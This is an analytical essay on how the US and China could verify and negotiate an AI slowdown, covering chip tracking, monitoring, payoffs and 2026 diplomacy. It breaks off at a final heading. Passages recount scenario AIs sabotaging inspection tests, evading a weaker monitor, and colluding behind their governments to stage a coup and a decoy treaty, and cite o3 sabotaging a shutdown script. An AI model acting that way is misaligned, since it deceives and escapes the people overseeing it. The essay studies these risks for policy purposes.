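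An appendix to AI 2027 describes four ways for the United States and China to check on each other. In one, intelligence agencies would use spies, hackers and satellites to look for signs of a large training run. This requires no permission from the other side and little new equipment. The AI Futures Project considers it the most vulnerable method, because a country could train its model on a hidden cluster under very tight security.

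Alternatively, both countries could turn off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. The team thinks this is the most reliable option because it is so simple. Inspectors don't need to interpret what a chip is doing if it has no power. But it would be extremely costly, because companies would lose the revenue from the many chips that could run research but also serve customers.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are devices in or around a chip that report or limit what it does, so the chip could keep working during a slowdown. Each country would register its most advanced chips with the other, which would then monitor them. AI 2027 describes a design that puts the chip and the monitoring device in a secure box, which checks that the chip's work complies with the agreed policy. Both countries would help design the boxes and supervise their installation, and inspectors would regularly check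 for tampering. This costs far less than leaving chips idle, but it gives a rival access to the country's most important data centres. The story's AIs are confident that such a scheme could work and have a plan for making the boxes tamper-resistant, but this is weak evidence about what human engineers could build.

Each side could use lie detectors to ask the other's officials whether their government was breaking the agreement, which could uncover hidden clusters that no device monitors. Today's lie detectors work badly. The team thinks advanced AI might fix this, but expects politicians to resist a technology that would make it harder for them to lie. Both sides would also have to trust the detector. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, China wouldn't trust one built by American AIs, and a misaligned Chinese AI might sabotage one built in China.

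Under the treaty that the two countries sign in the summer of 2028, their AIs design a new AI whose overriding goal is to enforce the treaty, and factories switch to tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace over several months. They don't have to find every hidden chip, because once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new AI, that AI will hunt for the remaining old chips. A country that broke the treaty with 30% of its chips replaced would have to fight the AI running on those chips as well as its rival.

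This comes too late to slow the takeoff, since only superintelligent AIs can design it. The negotiations also show how an AI could defeat an inspection. The Americans suspect that China's model is misaligned and offer a set of tests. China has older models build and run the tests, and the suspect model passes. The Americans then suggest that it sabotaged them, since it has effectively been running security in China's data centres. Inspectors who rely on AI face the same risk of sabotage.

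### How AI 2040 would find the chips

AI 2040's monitoring starts with chips and doesn't require superintelligence. It starts there because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute, and large clusters are easier to see than data or algorithms.

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, or make them, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC. The governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would put auditors in the factories. The governments would then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other country's auditors could inspect.

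Tracing chips from the factory works better than searching for secret data centres, because companies are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Tracing would still miss some chips. Alexander reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing ones. Kokotajlo said in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

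If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to the team's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the 280 million in the scenario when the deal begins. These estimates assume that the American government carries out the plan competently, and members of the team had different intuitions about them.

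Smuggling is a good test of how well sales records work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and news reports account for fewer than half that many. Sales records would show that the missing chips exist, but not where they are. The median is only about 0.24% of the much larger stock of chips in 2029, so past smuggling fits the team's range. Smuggling would be a serious problem if it kept pace with production until the deal.

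### How they would monitor the data centres

Inspectors could enforce much of the first year's ban on training by limiting how fast racks of chips can exchange data. During training, racks constantly send each other updates to the model's weights, whereas a rack that serves customers mostly receives and sends text. A full update to a model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a terabyte. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send it, while text would still get through easily. Training methods that need less communication would make this limit less effective, so it can't be the only safeguard.

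Inspectors could also check what the chips produce, using a network tap to copy the traffic on a data link without interrupting it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit in advance to a record of each computation, including the hardware it ran on and the time. Inspectors would then choose entries at random and repeat them on separate computers. If the declared model doesn't give the recorded output, the chips were running something other than the declared computation.

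Random checks can reliably catch large violations even when inspectors repeat very little of the work. If they recheck one computation in a thousand, a company that ran 5,000 forbidden ones would have about a 0.7% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of escaping detection. This works only if the record includes everything the chips did. Power meters can help verify that, because the declared computations should roughly match what the chips could do with the electricity they used.

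A country that doesn't trust its rival's chipmakers can't easily rely on monitoring features built into their chips, but it can build and attach its own external devices. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes this point in its title. The inspected country, in turn, worries that the inspectors' equipment will leak its secrets, so MIRI's design adds protections such as keeping the equipment off outside networks.

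The equipment looks affordable. Kokotajlo put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on traffic within a data centre would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the total up front, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion data centre.

### Would a small hidden cluster matter?

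The AI Futures Project assumes that each country will hide some chips, but argues that this would do limited harm because compute limits how fast research can go. In AI 2027's example, both countries turn off their chips and one secretly keeps a cluster with 5% of the former compute. That cluster could do research only about 5% as fast as before.

This holds if research speed is proportional to compute. If speed grew with the square root of compute instead, research on the hidden cluster would run at √0.05 ≈ 22% of the old speed. The square root is only an illustrative assumption. The table extends both cases to smaller clusters.

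| Hidden share of former compute | Speed if proportional | Time to do a year's research | Speed with the square root (illustration) | Time to do a year's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20 years | 22% | 4.5 years |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 67 years | 12% | 8 years |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 200 years | 7% | 14 years |

Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on where the project's research labour comes from. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed, a project that keeps all its researchers but only 5% of its chips runs at √0.05 = 22% of its old speed. If the researchers are AIs running on those same chips, the project also loses 95% of its labour, and its speed falls to √(0.05 × 0.05) = 5%. AI 2027's figure is therefore reasonable for a hidden project that has to run its own automated researchers. It's too low if people, or AIs running on declared chips,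 can supply the labour and leave the hidden chips free for experiments.

The danger from a hidden project also depends on how fast AI is progressing elsewhere. Plan S, the indefinite halt described in AI 2040, is meant to slow AI progress at least tenfold. If the rest of the world moved at exactly 10% of the old speed, a hidden project at 5% would still be slower, but one at 22% would be more than twice as fast and would eventually take the lead.

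Plan A deals with a hidden cluster by letting the monitored projects continue and giving them many more chips. If the hidden cluster stayed at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, its share of the world's compute would fall from 0.5% in 2029 to 0.0025% in 2034. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the team explains that "[a]lgorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

The cluster can still be large in absolute terms even as its share shrinks. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. A well-connected cluster of 1.5 million H100s running at 40% of that speed would take about 11 weeks to do 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the amount Agent-4 needs to learn human-level skills. A hidden project that had Agent-4's methods would therefore have plenty of compute to train such an AI, even if it couldn't run as many copies as its rivals.

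Hidden chips are also more dangerous if a covert project can use a published model instead of training its own. *AI 2040: Plan A* advises against publishing the weights of frontier models for this reason, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Without a slowdown, the team expects AI to go from outperforming top experts in every field to superintelligence in only two months. A covert project with few chips would need longer, but it would start with most of the development already done.

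### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that is much stricter than Plan A. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The ban would still allow training another GPT-3, but not another GPT-4, which took about twenty times the limit.

At the same 40% of full speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need 18 days to do 10²² operations and about five years to do 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to be covered couldn't realistically break the ban.

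Algorithmic progress would undo this. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need

10²⁴ / 10^(0.5 × 4) = 10²²

operations in four years. A cluster that now needs five years to train it would then need less than three weeks. If automated researchers made algorithmic progress ten times faster, this would take about five months instead of four years.

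Plan A has the same problem on a larger scale. The median hidden cluster has about 1/187 of the world's compute when the deal begins. After about four and a half years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace, it could do as much with its chips as the whole world could when the deal began. The team's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade therefore depends heavily on whether the plan holds back algorithmic progress.

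Some algorithmic gains may be less useful to small clusters. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If only the remaining tenth helped a small cluster, a hundredfold gain would take 40 years at the ordinary pace rather than four. An unsourced comment is not a sound basis for a treaty's limits, but the difference between four and 40 years makes the share that depends on scale one of the most useful things for researchers to measure.

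A treaty could lower its limits as algorithms improve, though it would then have to cover smaller and smaller computers. The MIRI draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Its drafters accept that the agreement would give up benefits of better AI and the American lead, cost industry and investors money, and risk leaking sensitive information. They think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

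Inspectors couldn't enforce a restriction on research with power meters alone, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper. They would also have to rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which involve people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use the chips' own features or devices attached to the chips. Each layer has different weaknesses, so anyone cheating would have to get past several at once.

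### Research can look like ordinary business

A large training run is easy to notice because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, uses a lot of power and sends huge amounts of data between racks. An automated researcher doesn't need any of this. When it reads a paper or writes code, the chips do the same kind of work as when a model answers a customer's question. Even if inspectors confirm that a data centre isn't training anything, it could still be running hundreds of thousands of automated researchers.

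Those researchers would eventually need to test their ideas, but experiments can be small. The compute for one training run of 10²⁷ operations is enough for 100,000 experiments of 10²² operations each. A limit on the size of a single run would restrict the large run but not the small experiments. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing a country's total training compute, or how it splits compute between training and running models, is not enough to tell whether it is keeping its promises.

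The company also has good reasons to keep inspectors from looking more closely. The instructions it gives its automated researchers describe its best ideas, and the results of their experiments are what rivals most want to steal. Customers also expect privacy. AI 2040 would protect only the customers' conversations, but an inspector can't always tell a research request from a customer's request without reading it, since either could be a request to fix code.

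The inspectors also need a clear rule to enforce. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for giving much detail on how to make compute visible but little on how the parties would decide which uses to allow. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests working out in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or other safer work. That would give inspectors specific activities to look for, although someone would still have to set the thresholds.

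### What inspectors could measure instead

The easiest rule to check may be one about which model a company uses. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives the example of proving that a company does its own AI research with a model that has passed certain tests. Rerunning a random sample of the model's work would show whether this was true. The same method could check a required waiting period between training a model and using it internally. Inspectors would record when the model finished training and then look for its outputs on the chips set aside for internal use.

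A limit on how much compute goes to research is harder to check, because inspectors have to know the purpose of each job. They could compare the work that a company says it did for customers with its billing and payment records, and ask some of the customers what they bought. They would also have to check that no customer was doing research on the company's behalf. If a company may use 5% of its compute to make AI more capable, and inspectors mistake another 5% used for that purpose for customer work, the company is using twice as much compute for research as the rule allows.

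Experiments vary enormously in size, so inspectors could start with the ones that use the most compute instead of examining every job. They could also measure how long AI agents work without a person checking on them and how much compute the company uses to run models for its own staff, and find out whether an AI can start a training run by itself. All of this bears directly on whether AI is driving the research, and inspectors could learn some of it without knowing what the research is about. Disclosure rules could make companies report some of the same numbers, but a rival government would want to confirm them itself.

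No single measurement would be enough to confirm a slowdown. A list of the largest computing jobs might miss small experiments, and agents could still do a great deal of work even if people checked them every hour. Inspectors would have stronger evidence if the logs, power use and staff accounts were all consistent.

### What exists, and what is still a proposal

| Status in late 2026 | Methods | What is missing |
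|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | Sales records, satellite images, power meters, companies' internal logs, basic network taps | A right for the other country to use them |
| Prototypes and test systems | Repeating a sample of a rack's work, wiping its memory, testing monitoring equipment against attackers | Proof that they work at full scale against a government |
| Proposals | Secure boxes designed by both countries, whitesites holding nearly all chips, foreign inspectors inside AI companies, MIRI's draft agreement | An agreement, and for the boxes a finished design |

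The prototypes are small. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network and repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, but a test is much better evidence than an untested design when the test plan is controlled by a team that is trying to break the system.

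Larger data centres will bring problems that one rack can't reveal. One example involves a rack's memory, which inspectors would like to erase regularly so that nobody can build up forbidden work there. In an early trial, erasing it took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes unerased.

Alexander reports that AI 2040's monitoring technology would take one to two years to be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements could use existing hardware, while others would need specialised devices in every data centre.

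So far there is little sign of a serious effort to build a system for checking a slowdown. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project building part of the system, reports that Amodo graded 17 engineering projects the AI 2040 approach requires and found four active, six not started and seven not on track. An estimate of one to two years therefore looks optimistic without a lot more money and staff. AI 2040 accepts that a delay would make its plan riskier, slower and more expensive, but still favors going ahead.

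### The case for sending inspectors now

Waiting even two years might be too long. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. By November, his team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed down. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China don't have to wait, because each could put human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. It calls this approach whole-lab inspection.

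The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to the company's code, messages, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question employees and sit beside them. Much of this monitoring already exists, because companies log their experiments and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. With this access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AIs that design their successors or a limit on what companies teach a model in the later stages of training.

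Sceptics object that the equipment for protecting secrets during an inspection isn't ready, and that a government determined to cheat could feed it false information. Whole-lab inspection avoids much of this problem by giving up on secrecy, which makes it a strong answer to the claim that verification must wait for new technology. Inspectors can visit the data centre, read the logs and talk to the staff instead of relying on a single sealed device. To deceive them, a company would have to keep its logs, its chips and the accounts of hundreds of employees consistent with one another.

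Inspection also means showing a rival nearly everything. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are leaking anyway, as employees change jobs, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies bribe staff or hack networks, so a rival would soon have the methods of any country that raced ahead. This is plausible, and it fits Aschenbrenner's description of lax security in 2024, although he thought companies could protect their most important secrets if they tried. But a country that steals some secrets learns less than one that is shown all of them, and a country with hidden chips could use what its inspectors learned. The argument is also much weaker for customers' private data than for trade secrets.

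AI Frontiers compares its proposal to nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. The precedent shows that rivals can accept intrusive visits. However, inspectors who read an AI company's work logs might learn how to build better AI, which isn't a comparable risk when they only count warheads.

Inspectors inside known companies also can't see projects elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for those projects by comparing chipmakers' sales with the declared chips, then checking satellite images and electricity use. It expresses confidence that this would work because so few companies make the chips. Judging by the smuggling estimates, counting the chips will probably be easier than finding them.

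The amount of work could also overwhelm inspectors. In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million people, so a thousand inspectors would each have to follow the work of 15,000. AI Frontiers suggests that the company's own AI agents, or trusted AIs from outside, could search the records for them. Outside AIs would be safer, since in AI 2027 OpenBrain relies on the weaker Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, and Agent-3 misses most of what Agent-4 is doing.

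Inspection would therefore work best if it began while people still did much of the research and could explain it. *Additional research for Plan A* similarly argues that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, because a covert project could then start with AIs that do most of its work. According to the same source, verification looks good if the deal begins a year before coding is automated, as it does in AI 2040, and better if it begins sooner.

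## Would the United States and China agree to a slowdown?

Inspectors can start work only after both governments agree to let them in. In AI 2027, the United States and China sign no agreement until superintelligent AIs negotiate one for them. In reality, the two governments had begun to talk about AI by late 2026, but neither had agreed to limit AI research.

### How diplomacy fails in AI 2027

In August 2027, American diplomats in the story consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like. They wonder whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. But the US government prefers to act on its own to increase its lead over China.

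China wants a treaty more than the United States does because it is losing. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has an AI progress multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. China approaches American diplomats, but the two sides reach no agreement. Meanwhile, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips.

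After the leak in October, leaders from Europe, China, India, Israel and Russia hold summits to demand a pause. In the race ending, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in November in return for a treaty to pause. DeepCent is three months behind, he knows that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans want their government to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

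In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has lost its lead by December 2027, but the merger has given it five times DeepCent's compute. China fears it will soon be unable to catch up, so it wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss five options: do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the two countries' research into one international project, or set up a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

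The AI Futures Project writes that the main problem is "not technical but political". In its scenario, neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that monitoring equipment can guarantee the other's honesty, though their engineers think it can. This distrust is partly a technical problem, since a long record of successful tests might have changed the governments' minds. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls and requires tracking devices in all chips.

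When the President chooses to race again in February 2028, he hopes that China won't go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

### Treaties written by AIs

The breakthrough comes in July 2028, three months after superintelligence arrives, when China's model, DeepCent-2, makes an offer to OpenBrain's Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. DeepCent-2 admits that it is misaligned and does not care about China. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources.

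Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 also write a public decoy treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. The new AI that enforces the decoy also secretly enforces the real deal. Safer-4 tells the White House about both agreements, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The coup in China follows in 2030.

In AI 2027's race ending, the American and Chinese superintelligences arrange a treaty in 2029, after both countries have built up huge arsenals of new weapons. The two AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor that they say will want both countries to flourish, and international monitors watch America replace its chips. AI 2027 calls the deal a sham because both AIs are misaligned. They reach a genuine compromise with each other, but their successor shares their goals and has no rival to restrain it.

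Both endings therefore assume that the two countries reach no binding deal before superintelligence. Neither treaty slows the research that led to superintelligence, and in both cases China's leaders sign something that their own AI has misrepresented to them. AI 2040 instead assumes a deal in 2029, a year before an automated coder arrives. It recommends that deal but gives it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, so the two scenarios don't contradict each other.

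### What each side stands to gain

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why the two governments in AI 2027 want different things. Suppose a country gets 100 points if it reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it, 20 if the other country does, and 60 if they get there together and share the benefits. Both get nothing if misaligned AIs take over. The chance of a takeover is 40% if either country races and 20% if both hold back. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

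If both race, each can expect 0.6 × (100 + 20) / 2 = 36 points. The table gives America's points first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 48, 48 | 12, 60 |
| America races | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

The United States and China both do better by holding back together than by racing each other. But the United States can raise its score by racing whatever China does, from 48 to 60 if China holds back and from 12 to 36 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race. This temptation led Aschenbrenner to call a safety treaty fanciful.

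Changing the assumptions changes the result.

| Illustrative case | Both race (America, China) | Both hold back | One races alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 36, 36 | 48, 48 | 60 | Each is tempted to break a deal |
| Racing carries a 60% risk of takeover | 24, 24 | 48, 48 | 40 | Each keeps a deal if it expects the other to |
| America has an 80% chance of winning | 50, 22 | 48, 48 | 60 | America refuses an even split |
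| Both changes | 34, 14 | 48, 48 | 40 | Both prefer an even split to a race |

Fear of losing control of AI makes the biggest difference to whether the two countries would agree. Once the risk from racing passes 52%, a country does worse by breaking the deal than by keeping it. Each side then needs only to be confident that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe this situation as a trust dilemma.

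A lead makes a country more likely to win, and so does a larger share of the world's compute. With an 80% chance of winning, America slightly prefers the race to an even split, which would more than double China's score. America has roughly those odds in November 2027 of the race ending. In December of the slowdown ending, the two countries' models are equally good, but OpenBrain's extra compute still gives America reason to expect to win. If China's threats of war raised the overall risk of disaster from 40% to 43%, however, America would narrowly prefer the even split.

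Good checks make cheating less attractive. Suppose cheating is caught in time with probability d, and the other country then starts racing too. In the first case, cheating is worth 60 − 24d points, which is less than 48 if d is above 0.5. To deter cheating, inspectors would therefore have to catch more than half of all violations early enough for the other country to respond.

People who disagree about a deal often disagree about these inputs. Lifland's estimates for AI 2040 imply a 75% risk of a misaligned takeover in a race and 28% under Plan A. At those risks, even a country certain to win the race would get only 25 points by racing, compared with 43 from an even split. With risks of 5% and 3% instead, a United States with an 80% chance of winning would get 80 points by racing and 58 from the split.

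### Is a shared danger enough for a bargain?

AI 2040's case for a deal relies on leaders becoming as worried as its authors are. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, AI 2040's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how much superintelligence matters but will change its position when the stakes become obvious. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to accepting an international system that exposes their research and limits their military.

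Friedman mainly objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who inspects military sites. AI 2040 makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

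The example suggests that some terms could still suit both countries. If America has an 80% chance of winning and racing carries a 40% risk, America would accept a deal that gave it at least 63 of the 120 points, and China would accept one that gave it at least 27. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave America between 63 and 93 points to a race. An even split would give America 60, slightly less than it would accept.

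This range exists only because the deal makes a takeover less likely. If the takeover risks were 5% and 3%, the range would shrink from 30 points to about two and a half. Friedman is right that a common danger isn't a bargain in itself, but the more a deal reduces the danger, the more room there is to bargain. The calculation assumes that the two countries can divide the benefits as easily as money, which is optimistic when the benefits include military power.

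His point about keeping the deal is harder to answer. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Suppose the deal gives America 75 points and China 45. After allowing for the 20% risk, China's share is worth 36, compared with the 22 it could expect from a race. But if China catches up during the slowdown and has an even chance of winning, a race is also worth 36 and China gains nothing by staying in the deal. AI 2040's plan is for China to catch up, so the terms would probably have to change during the slowdown.

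Terms that favour America also require stricter checks on China. If America got 75 points and China 45, inspectors would need at least a 62.5% chance of catching Chinese cheating in time, up from 50% in the first case.

Friedman also doubts that either government could do what AI 2040 asks. American AI companies and data centres are private, Congress controls spending, courts can block seizures, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is badly suited to independent audits and to telling the truth about military work. He says the plan assumes each country has the strengths of both systems. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also bargain over their part in the chip supply chain. Friedman reports that AI 2040's own analysis estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired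 within ten years.

He would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for the most dangerous abilities, limited visits to civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return. Each government could withdraw its concessions if the other cheated. This is a more believable way to build trust, but it takes time. In November 2026 the AI 2027 team moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from 2030, the date in AI 2040, to 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down. On that schedule, the two countries could still be negotiating over data centre visits during the takeoff.

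### The case against arms control

Some opponents think a deal would be a mistake even if both governments signed it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. The paper compares the cheating it expects from China to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements.

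They also think that meaningful checks on a hostile government are almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. (A note at the end says that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this passage.) Instead, they want the United States to go as fast as possible and keep China from getting chips, chipmaking tools and talent. They say outside estimates suggest that the American advantages in these areas could last five to ten years.

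Cheating is a serious concern. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, and in the example above, a cheater who isn't caught gains a lot. The two countries also have different legal systems, so an American company might face lawsuits or whistleblowers where a Chinese company would have its government's protection.

But China's weak position also gives it a reason to keep a deal, because if it expects to lose a race, restarting one by breaking the agreement could leave it worse off. The objection to inspections is much stronger against rules on how people use AI than against limits on large training runs or clusters, which inspectors can check without reading every request.

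An embargo, the alternative to a treaty, also depends on tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg describe how leaky the present controls are. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't track chips well enough for a treaty, they will struggle to enforce an embargo too, especially without inspectors inside China.

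The recommendation's most important omission is the risk that America loses control of its own AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They treat this as a reason to stop AI from spreading, but it is also a reason to worry about racing. An embargo on China would not make the leading American model safer.

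### The case that restraint serves both sides

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that holding back would benefit both countries even without a deal on superintelligence. It proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres the two countries can build. It argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI companies would gain if they all spent less and let revenue catch up. The limit would also give China time to build up demand at home and the United States time to fix its energy policy. The piece predicts a stock market correction, but argues that one now would be better than a larger one later.

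A cap on new data centres would be easy to check and popular with people who oppose them, but it would be a weak limit on automated research. Companies could still run AI researchers in their existing data centres and make progress through better algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. The cap would slow a takeoff more if chips for experiments turned out to be the main bottleneck.

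AI Frontiers bases its case on risks that would hurt both countries wherever they began, such as rogue AIs, terrorists using AI to build weapons, and mass unemployment. Such a shock could pressure both governments at once. If the United States then slowed its own companies and offered inspections in both countries, China would have a strong incentive to accept.

This is a good reason to think the two countries have some interests in common. It doesn't show that they would agree on terms, since a country can fear unemployment or terrorism and still want to stay ahead. AI Frontiers describes a fallback in which either country could slow the other through export controls, interference with chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. AI 2027's slowdown ending gives a reason to doubt that this would work, since DeepCent reaches superintelligence despite American cyberattacks.

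### Agreements in other scenarios

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios, each with two endings. According to the think tank's *The future of AI*, the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the most advanced systems.

One ending of "The Plateau", a scenario in Özcan, Juijn and colleagues' *Advanced AI* (2025), does lead to coordinated laws. In it, an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against misuse. Researchers remove the safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the unprotected versions to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China hastily pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

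The three governments reach that agreement after the damage, and it concerns a threat they all want to stop. They also give up little in their race with one another. By then, most policymakers in the scenario have stopped believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military advantage. The laws ban publication rather than training, so a company like OpenBrain could comply by keeping its models private. An AI summit later that year attracts mostly Western countries.

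In tabletop exercises, players react to each other instead of following one author's plot. How often players in the AI 2027 exercise reach a deal would therefore be some evidence about bargaining late in a race. It would be weaker evidence about whether governments could agree now, because play starts after the United States has automated coding and the players don't have to win over a legislature or a ruling party.

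### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two countries held an official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026, in Beijing. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation on safety can exist alongside competition.

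When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump prefers that name for AI in general, while China calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both describe it as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about limiting superintelligence.

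*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi publicly called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is". Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In AI 2027, the President turns down a pause for much the same reason.

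On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to a second ChinaTechNews.com report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

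These details will determine whether the channel is useful. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn. Without them, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Each government must also learn of incidents before it can report them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain assures the President that its models are obedient, so he would have had nothing to report to China before the leak.

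Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they didn't go into what it means. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China.

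The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### How close are these steps to a limit on research?

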